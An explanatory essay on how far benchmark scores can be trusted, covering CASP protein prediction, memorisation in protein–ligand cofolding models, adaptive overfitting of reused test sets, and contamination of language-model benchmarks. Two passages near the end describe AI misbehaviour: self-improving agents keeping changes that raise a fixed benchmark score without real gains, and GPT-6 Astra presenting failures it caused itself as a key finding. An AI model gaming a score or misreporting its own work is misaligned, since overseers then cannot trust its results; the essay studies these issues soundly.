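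Results were worse for structures made of several molecules. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the protein complexes as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many consisted of an antibody attached to its target. Amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as they evolve, and prediction methods rely a lot on this pattern. It doesn't help with an antibody and the virus it attacks, because the two have no shared evolutionary history.

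For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, almost all predictions were poor unless the archive already contained a related structure, and deep learning did no better than older methods. RNA has far fewer published structures to learn from than proteins do, and in 2024 the archive released only 116 entries consisting of RNA alone. Entrants also did badly at predicting how tightly drug-like molecules bind. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with experiment, which means they put roughly 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the measured structures did not improve their predictions.

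CASP aimed the 2026 round, CASP17, at these weak areas by asking laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA unlike anything in the archive, and proteins with few known relatives. A lower average in 2026 would therefore not show that methods had got worse. The first results reported from the conference in Rome are rankings. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) describe a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin that came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. But a team can come first in a category where everyone does badly, so the rankings don't show how much antibody predictions have improved.

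### Sorting cases by similarity to the training data

Drug designers want to know the position and orientation, or pose, that a small molecule (a ligand) will take in a protein. Newer AI models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein and ligand together, which chemists call cofolding. Developers usually test these models on structures released after a cutoff date, so the exact answers cannot be in the training data. But laboratories often publish many similar structures, so a structure released after the cutoff may still closely resemble one the model was trained on.

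Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure the effect. They first released it in 2025. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems that the archive released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four AI models they tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each system they searched the older structures for the closest match, using the score

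$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times (\text{ligand overlap}) \times (\text{pocket coverage})$$

Ligand overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well two poses match in volume and chemical features. Pocket coverage is the fraction of the amino acids around the new ligand that line up with those around the old one. An overlap of 0.6 with a pocket coverage of 0.5 gives a similarity of 30. A prediction succeeds if the ligand's typical error is below 2 ångströms and a separate score for its distances to the protein is above 0.8.

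All four AI models did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, and three other publicly described AI models succeeded on 16% to 28%. *Pearl* (2025) reports a 74% success rate for AlphaFold 3 over the whole benchmark. The 29% and 74% are not strictly comparable, because *Pearl* judges success by the ligand's position and physical plausibility, without the score for distances to the protein. However, the gap is much too large for that to be the likely explanation. Morehead and Cheng (2024) had already found, on a separate benchmark, that AlphaFold 3 had difficulty with new kinds of pose.

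An average like 74% depends heavily on the mix of cases. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older benchmark that many developers use. Suppose a method gets 85% of these familiar cases right and 40% of the others. It would then average

$$0.75 \times 85 + 0.25 \times 40 \approx 74\%$$

on Runs N' Poses and 79% on PoseBusters. In a drug project where four out of five cases were unfamiliar, it would average 49%. The least familiar cases hardly affect the average at all. In the version of the benchmark on a public data site, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, 76 of the 2,073 systems have a similarity below 20. A method whose success rate on those fell from 30% to zero would lose only about one point overall.

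### Memory or difficulty

Unfamiliar complexes are unlikely to be harder as physics problems. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a rigid protein. They gave it the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. A real user, however, would not have the true shape to start from.

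They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar older structure, fitting the new ligand onto the old one and making small adjustments to avoid collisions. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when they counted only the ligand's position. The comparison favoured copying, because they used the measured answer to find the best structure to copy, but it shows how well copying could do. They conclude that current cofolding methods largely memorise poses.

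More training data did not obviously help. Boltz-2, a later version of Boltz-1, was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries, with a cutoff of June 2023. When Škrinjar and colleagues tested it on structures released after that date, more of the cases had close relatives in its training data, but at the same level of similarity it was no more accurate than Boltz-1. AlphaFold 2 had generalised much better with single proteins, and Škrinjar and colleagues suggest this was because it could use evolutionary patterns in billions of protein sequences. The cofolding methods have no comparable source of information about ligands.

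Walters describes a more direct test by Matthew Masters and colleagues, who changed the amino acids around a ligand so that the binding site should have disappeared or become blocked. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand within 2.3 ångströms of its original position in every case. The test covered only three complexes, but the result is what one would expect from an AI model that has learned where ligands usually go without learning why.

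Similarity to a training case does not guarantee success either. Some proteins have a main binding site and a secondary one. Eva Nittinger and colleagues collected 16 with known structures for both, and Walters reran part of their study with Boltz-1. It placed most of the main-site ligands correctly, but its errors for the secondary sites were mostly above 10 ångströms, because it tended to put those ligands in the main site too. All these structures were old enough to have been in the training data, but main-site examples are much more common in that data, which may have biased Boltz-1 toward the main site.

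### Results that qualify the decline

Walters notes that developers tend to be optimistic about the curve because they think most drug discovery concerns familiar proteins. Many drug designers say they mostly work on new ones, and he suspects the truth is in between. The decline also affects some parts of the prediction more than others. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the methods usually modelled the protein around the ligand well and that finding the pocket was not the main problem. The methods' successes at low similarity mostly involved common ligands, such as helper molecules that many proteins use, which appear in the training data in many pockets.

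*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* gives a more favourable result. It tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on ligands that bind one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Each put more than 90% of the ligands in the right part of the binding site, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. They also predicted more than half of the poses to within 2 ångströms, and did well on some ligands unlike those in the training data. However, every test used the same protein, and earlier structures of it with other ligands were available. The result is good evidence about new molecules in a familiar binding site, a common situation once a drug project is under way.

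The decline can be reduced. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced in February that its system IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, against 23% for AlphaFold 3. The 23% is lower than AlphaFold 3's 29% on the 90 ligands, but with so few cases, a six-point difference can easily come from which ones are included. IsoDDE was tested on held-out cases whose answers were already public, so the test lacked the protection of a blind contest. According to Scientific American, the company is keeping the system private, which leaves other scientists guessing how to match it.

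Laboratories often deposit a structure in the archive months before its release, so which structures count as new depends on which of the two dates the cutoff uses. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 systems from Runs N' Poses because laboratories had deposited them by the cutoff, although the archive released them later.

A drug designer could tolerate many wrong predictions if the software reliably flagged them. Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well each cofolding method's confidence score separated right poses from wrong ones. Boltz-1's score was correct 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how similar the case was to the training data, and the other methods' scores were correct less than 75% of the time. Accuracy did not consistently fall on unfamiliar cases. But Škrinjar and colleagues chose each method's score threshold using the same predictions they then judged, so these figures are probably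 somewhat too high for new predictions.

### What a blind test leaves open

Chemists run a similar contest for crystals. A molecule can often pack into several crystal structures, which matters for medicines because the different crystals may dissolve at different rates. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre gives entrants a molecule's chemical structure and withholds its measured crystal structure. In the seventh round, whose results appeared in 2024, entrants first generated possible crystal structures for seven targets and later ranked standard sets of candidates by stability. Many groups found the measured crystal structures of a small agrochemical molecule, but few succeeded with the more complicated targets. In the ranking stage, density functional calculations generally agreed with experiment within their expected errors.

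Separating the two stages shows whether a method failed to find the right answer or found it and ranked it too low. Škrinjar and colleagues made a similar comparison using all 25 poses that each cofolding method generated per case. Choosing the best of the 25 by comparing them with the correct answer raised the success rate, but the rate still fell as similarity to known structures decreased, because in unfamiliar cases the right pose was often not among the 25.

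Entrants in a blind test cannot tune on the answers, but the organisers can still choose targets that resemble known cases. The ligand targets in CASP16 came mostly from drug companies, and 189 of the 229 involved one protein, autotaxin. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaFold 3, which they ran for comparison, averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best entrants averaged 0.69. The archive already held structures of these proteins with other ligands, and fragments similar to many of the new molecules, so the high score is weak evidence of how well AlphaFold 3 would predict unfamiliar targets.

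*Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes another blind contest, on antiviral drugs, in which several cofolding entries got more than 80% of the poses right. A simple baseline that shaped each new ligand to match ones already published got about 70% right, so copying known poses was enough to achieve most of that success. In CASP16, only one ligand target came from a search for new classes of compound, and one group predicted an accurate pose for it.

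## Image-recognition test sets reused for years

CASP's organisers find new proteins for every contest, but image-recognition researchers measured about a decade of progress on the same few sets of pictures. The two best known are CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers train a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, on one part of the collection and report its accuracy on another part, the test set. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), they commonly then adjust the classifier's settings and test it again on the same pictures. In theory, this can push scores well above the classifier's true accuracy. When a group collected new pictures in 2019, the scores did fall, but mostly for other reasons.

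### How far a score can be from the truth

Call a classifier's accuracy over all the pictures that could have been in the test set its true accuracy. Take one classifier, fixed before anyone has looked at the test set. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on $n$ test items differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ such classifiers, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, every measured accuracy lies within

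$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth.

For 1,000 classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 10.6. With 1,000 test items, $\varepsilon$ is about 7.3 percentage points. With 50,000 items, the number of images researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.0 point. Because $k$ appears inside a logarithm, increasing it to a million classifiers would raise $\varepsilon$ for 50,000 items only to 1.3 points.

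The formula assumes that the researcher fixed all 1,000 classifiers before seeing any score. Keeping what worked and dropping what didn't breaks that assumption. Even if the researcher learns only whether each classifier passed or failed, there are two possible second classifiers, four possible third ones, and about $2^{1000}$ possibilities by the thousandth round. The formula must cover all of them, since nobody knows in advance which ones the researcher will try. With $k = 2^{1000}$, it gives 8.3 points at 50,000 items instead of 1.0, and a useless 59 points at 1,000 items. Most leaderboards publish exact scores, which allow far more possibilities than a pass or a fail.

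Adaptive overfitting is the error that arises when people choose classifiers in light of earlier scores on the same test set. Keeping the test items secret does not prevent it, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out, because the scores themselves carry information about the answers. (Test questions that leak into training data are a separate problem.)

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

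In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how misleading this feedback can be by simulating a contestant who never looks at the data. The simulation is modeled on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions on a shared dataset. Kaggle scores each entry on some of the test items for a public leaderboard, and on the rest for a private ranking that it reveals at the end. The simulation has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and the contestant does not know which 4,000 of them count for the public leaderboard.

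The contestant submits many lists of random answers and notes the public score of each. By chance, about half the lists score above 50%. The contestant keeps only these and submits one last list, which answers each question by the majority vote of the lists kept.

A random list typically scores within about 0.8 points of 50% on 4,000 questions, so the surviving lists average only about 50.6%, but a majority vote combines their small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, roughly 500 survive, and their majority vote should be right on about 61% of the public questions and about half of the other 8,000. If the contestant had fixed all the lists in advance, the formula would have limited the error to 3.6 points. With feedback, the error is 11 points, and it grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ until the score nears 100%.

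Few contestants would do this on purpose, but ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had random values for 10,000 variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data and checked each against the held-out data. She kept those that correlated in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest in a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Because she had used the held-out set to choose the variables, it was no longer a fair test.

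### Two ways to limit the feedback

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. When she submits a classifier, the program computes its accuracy on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, the program returns the training figure, and she learns only that the two roughly agree. For example, if a classifier had 70% accuracy on the training data and 69% on the held-out data, she would get 70%. If the figures differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with some noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. If the held-out accuracy were 58% instead, she would get a figure near 58%. The program stops answering once the budget runs out.

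The method guarantees that, with probability $1-\beta$, all of $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget $B$ runs out, provided that the number of held-out items is at least about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\!\left(B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right)$$

times a constant. The first factor is roughly what the analyst would need if she had fixed all her questions in advance. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with $n$, as long as few of them use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit as at most about $n^2$ bad hypotheses. The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique for making published answers depend very little on any single record.

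The theorem's constant is so large that guaranteeing 1,000 answers to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires about 7 million held-out items for each unit of a small budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings. With 10,000 held-out items, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the random data. When they gave 20 of the variables a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The case for using the method on datasets of ordinary size therefore rests more on simulations than on the theorem.

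Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for contests, where organisers need an accurate figure only for the best entry so far. The leaderboard compares each new entry's accuracy with the best published figure. If the new accuracy is higher by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so the contestant cannot tell a slightly better entry from a much worse one.

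The best score can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches 100%, so there are far fewer possible histories than with full feedback. Blum and Hardt show that after $k$ entries the published figure is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the best true accuracy so far, except with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

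With 50,000 test items and steps of 5 points, this guarantees an error of at most about 10 points after 1,000 entries and 11 points after a million. If the leaderboard published exact scores, the voting trick would reach about 99% with a million random lists of yes-or-no answers. With 1,000 lists it would gain only 3 points, which is less than the error the guarantee allows, so the guarantee is mainly useful against very large numbers of entries.

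For real contests, Blum and Hardt recommend a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose, which publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the statistical noise in the comparison. It stayed accurate under a random-guess attack they had adapted to be more effective against it. When they applied it to 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it changed only a few places among the top ten. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this result suggests that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it helps.

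*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that lets contestants severely overfit the leaderboard when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds.

### New pictures for old benchmarks

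A decade of reuse could have made the published scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet meaningless. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in the same way as the old ones for their paper *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 unused pictures from the same source collection, and two graduate students labelled them. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them. They chose 10,000 of these and ran published classifiers on both new sets.

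Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
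| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

To interpret the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. In terms of accuracy $A$, with $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets and $D$ and $D'$ for the wider collections of pictures they represent,

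$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance, which accounts for about 1 point at most with 10,000 new pictures. Recent classifiers dropped less than older ones. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. This is evidence against a large amount of adaptive overfitting, which should have made recent classifiers drop the most because their designers had more earlier results to learn from.

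This argument is weaker than it looks for CIFAR-10. A classifier that is already 98.4% accurate makes few errors, so its accuracy tends to fall less when the pictures get slightly harder. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. The classifiers' stable ranking is better evidence against strong adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues also note that their test could not detect overfitting that lowered every classifier's score by about the same amount.

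Recht's team then showed how much accuracy depends on the choice of pictures. The online workers had judged whether each candidate picture showed its supposed category, and a picture's selection frequency is the share who said yes. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, all with correct labels. On the set whose selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. On a set of pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points, and on the most frequently selected pictures it rose by 2.1. This range of about 14 points is as large as the whole spread in accuracy among the tested neural networks that outperformed AlexNet.

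### A mistake in matching the pictures

The 11.8-point drop comes from the set that Recht's team matched to the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was less close than it seemed. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the selection frequencies were noisy. The original pictures had already passed ImageNet's quality checks, while many of the Flickr candidates were poor. If one picture from each group had a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr picture's frequency was more likely to be an overestimate.

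Engstrom's team compares this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times in a row, and only new flips can tell it apart from a rigged one. Similarly, Recht's team had found similar average selection frequencies for the old and new pictures (71% and 73%), but they had used the same readings to choose the new pictures. When Engstrom's team asked 40 new workers about each picture, the averages were 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new test set was harder than its makers thought.

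After this correction, an estimated 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for roughly that much at most, on average, and other differences between the two sets probably explain part of it. The correction also removes one of the original arguments against adaptive overfitting. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test now goes with about 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, so there is no longer clear evidence that better classifiers lose less.

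### What happened in Kaggle contests

Kaggle's records allow a cleaner test because the site usually splits test items at random into public and private sets, which rules out distribution shift. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores from 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Private scores closely followed public ones in all but one of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. The largest had more than 35,000 entries.

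Among the top 10% of entries, the gap was still usually below 1 point, and in one large contest the private scores were higher. More sensitive statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to matter much. The clear exceptions were contests with very small test sets or non-random splits. One public test set had only 90 items, and another contest used brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

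They also question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. Their data can't show whether it does, because Kaggle limits how often teams may submit. Individual teams can still overestimate how well they are doing. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with nearly 2,000 participants on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private leaderboard.

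### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers already act as if they were using the Ladder. These researchers check whether a new classifier clearly beats the best one so far and pay little attention to small differences, so they learn much less about the test set than the contestant who recorded the score of every random list.

The classifiers were also much more alike than random lists. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity allows a test set to be reused for longer. If two classifiers get mostly the same pictures wrong, an unusually easy test set raises both scores about equally, so it has little effect on which one looks better. Higher accuracy also helps, because chance then affects scores less. On 1,000 items, chance typically moves a 50% classifier's score by 1.6 percentage points and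 a 95% classifier's score by 0.7.

ImageNet's many categories may also have protected it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites 2019 work showing that more categories can reduce the bias from reusing a test set. With 1,000 categories, a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so scoring one gives little information. The number of categories cannot explain the similar results on Kaggle's yes-or-no contests, and it explains less about CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

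In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a way to estimate how much reusing a test set could distort its scores. They ask how much information it would take to describe a classifier to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from results on the test set. If 200 bits are enough, there are at most $2^{200}$ classifiers to allow for. Using that number as $k$ in the first formula gives an error of at most 3.8 points on 50,000 items, however many scores the designers looked at. A classifier fitted to chance features of the test set would need a much longer description.

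Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another. Several of the explanations depend on how people work, and AI agents may work differently. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers agents that change their own design and keep a change if it raises their score on a fixed benchmark. It cites several studies in which such agents often accepted changes that did not really help and performed worse in use. An agent can try far more versions than a human team, and it has no reason to ignore small differences in score unless its designers give it one.

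Under REUSE, the paper's remedy, the agent receives only a pass or fail result for each change. REUSE divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of passes and failures, using the same counting argument that raised the count from 1,000 classifiers to $2^{1000}$. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* extends the theory to leaderboards that give more feedback, reporting several measures for each entry, and includes experiments on language-model benchmarks.

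### Rankings that survive and scores that do not

The best ImageNet classifier in Recht's study had an error rate of 17.1% on the original pictures and 27.8% on the new ones. The original test was good enough for choosing it over AlexNet, but badly misleading for anyone who needed an error rate below 20%, whatever caused the increase. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates in general.

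Even the rankings carry over only to fairly similar pictures. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports that accuracy on the original test correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on Recht's new pictures, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. Limiting feedback would not fix this. *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that developers who never see a test item can still specialise in the kind of item the test contains.

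*BioBench* (2025) compared 46 vision models on ImageNet and on nine scientific image tasks. The rank agreement was 0.55, and in about 22% of pairs, the model with the higher ImageNet score did worse on the scientific tasks. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the agreement fell to 0.42 and the share of such pairs rose to 30%. Some decline is normal when models have similar scores, because small differences can reverse their order. But a laboratory would probably choose a model from this top group, where the ImageNet ranking is less reliable.

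## Language-model benchmarks compared with new questions and real work

Researchers reused ImageNet's test pictures for years, but they kept them out of the training data. Nobody can be sure of that with a language model, because it is trained on an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web, that may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This problem is called contamination. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that large benchmarks often incorporate older ones, which makes it hard to trace where a question has appeared before. An outsider who sees only the total score can hardly detect an overlap with the training data unless the developer reports it.

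A score can also mislead without contamination, because developers can train an AI model on a benchmark's style of question. Benchmark designers often pick questions that current AI models get wrong, which tunes the test to those models' weaknesses.

### Newly written questions

The simplest check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty without help from AI. Some AI models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, called GSM1k, but the most capable models' scores fell very little. Scores tended to fall more for models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems, so these models had probably memorised some of them. Even these models solved many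 of the new problems.

Mathematics contests produce new questions every year. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested AI models on contest problems soon after they appeared. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American school contest whose problems were already online, but the best models also did well on new, harder contests.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested AI models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The models had to name the file that contained a bug from the bug's description, without seeing any code. They named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside it. They may have reached 53% because some file names are easy to guess from a bug report. The 23-point difference suggests that the models remembered something about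 the benchmark's projects.

A larger drop appeared in 2026 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote more tasks and kept them private. The table compares five AI models' scores.

| AI model | Public tasks (%) | Mercor's private tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
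| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Mercor benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks, and the private tasks may be harder than the public ones. But harder tasks alone would probably have lowered all five scores by similar amounts, whereas Fable 5 went from last to first. The other four models had been within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so the changes in their order mean little. The ImageNet rankings changed much less when the pictures were replaced, although they covered dozens of classifiers with a far wider range of scores.

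Some organisations now keep part of their tests private from the start. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, has a second, private set for measuring overfitting to the public one, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025). Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over a few versions. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on the index when OpenAI released it, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 66. Four days later, a new version of the index gave them 55 and 57, and three days after that they tied at 53.

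Neither AI model had changed. Artificial Analysis had added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science benchmark on which the best models all scored near the top. Retiring such a test makes sense. Jiang and colleagues mention a toxic-language benchmark that safety researchers kept using after 2024, although by 2023 it could no longer distinguish versions of GPT. Still, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its five-point lead relied on a selection of tests that was in use for four days.

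### Questions chosen because AI models failed them

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The filter guaranteed low scores for AI models like those used in it, so 2.7% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o would answer expert questions correctly in general.

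A filter of this kind also lets mistakes through. If the official answer to a question is wrong, an AI model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail, and the question stays in. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, which found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. An AI model that solved all 99 correctly would score only about 84%.

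A small error rate among submissions can produce a figure like that. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong official answers, and AI models can solve 85% of the other 970. The filter removes about 825 sound questions and keeps about 145. It also keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, so their share rises from 3% to about 17%. This share grows as the AI models used in the filter get better.

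Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from social-media posts about simple mistakes by AI models, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, and wrote new questions that each test one basic skill. A question had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five AI models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final exam has 136 original questions, each with three close variations, for a total of 544.

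The five best of 18 AI models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Much of the drop from about 97% to 86% is what one would expect from the stricter rule. If an AI model is right with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent tries, then

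$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all right}) = p^k$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $k = 4$, the chance that at least one try is right is almost exactly 100%, and the chance that all four are right is 88.5%. The exam therefore showed how much a 3% error rate matters when every answer must be right, for example in an automated process that nobody checks, but it didn't uncover a weakness that the single-try score had missed.

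The filter also makes progress look faster than it is. Its five AI models gave a total of 20 answers to each candidate question. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%. Some questions probably got in because of a single unlucky answer and were never very hard for these models. Scores on those questions would rise on a second attempt even if the models had not improved. Engstrom and colleagues found the same kind of selection effect in the new ImageNet pictures that Recht's team chose using noisy readings.

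Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of that progress must be real, since developers released several stronger AI models in that time. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. Scores will probably fall when Google adds these questions to the exam, even if the models haven't become worse.

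### Scores and professional work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of general ability. In October 2026 it also tested AI models on work that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

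Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the AI models it was testing.

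Epoch's index had predicted this tie fairly well. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. However, the totals don't show differences in individual areas, such as Fable 5.1's three-point lead on software engineering.

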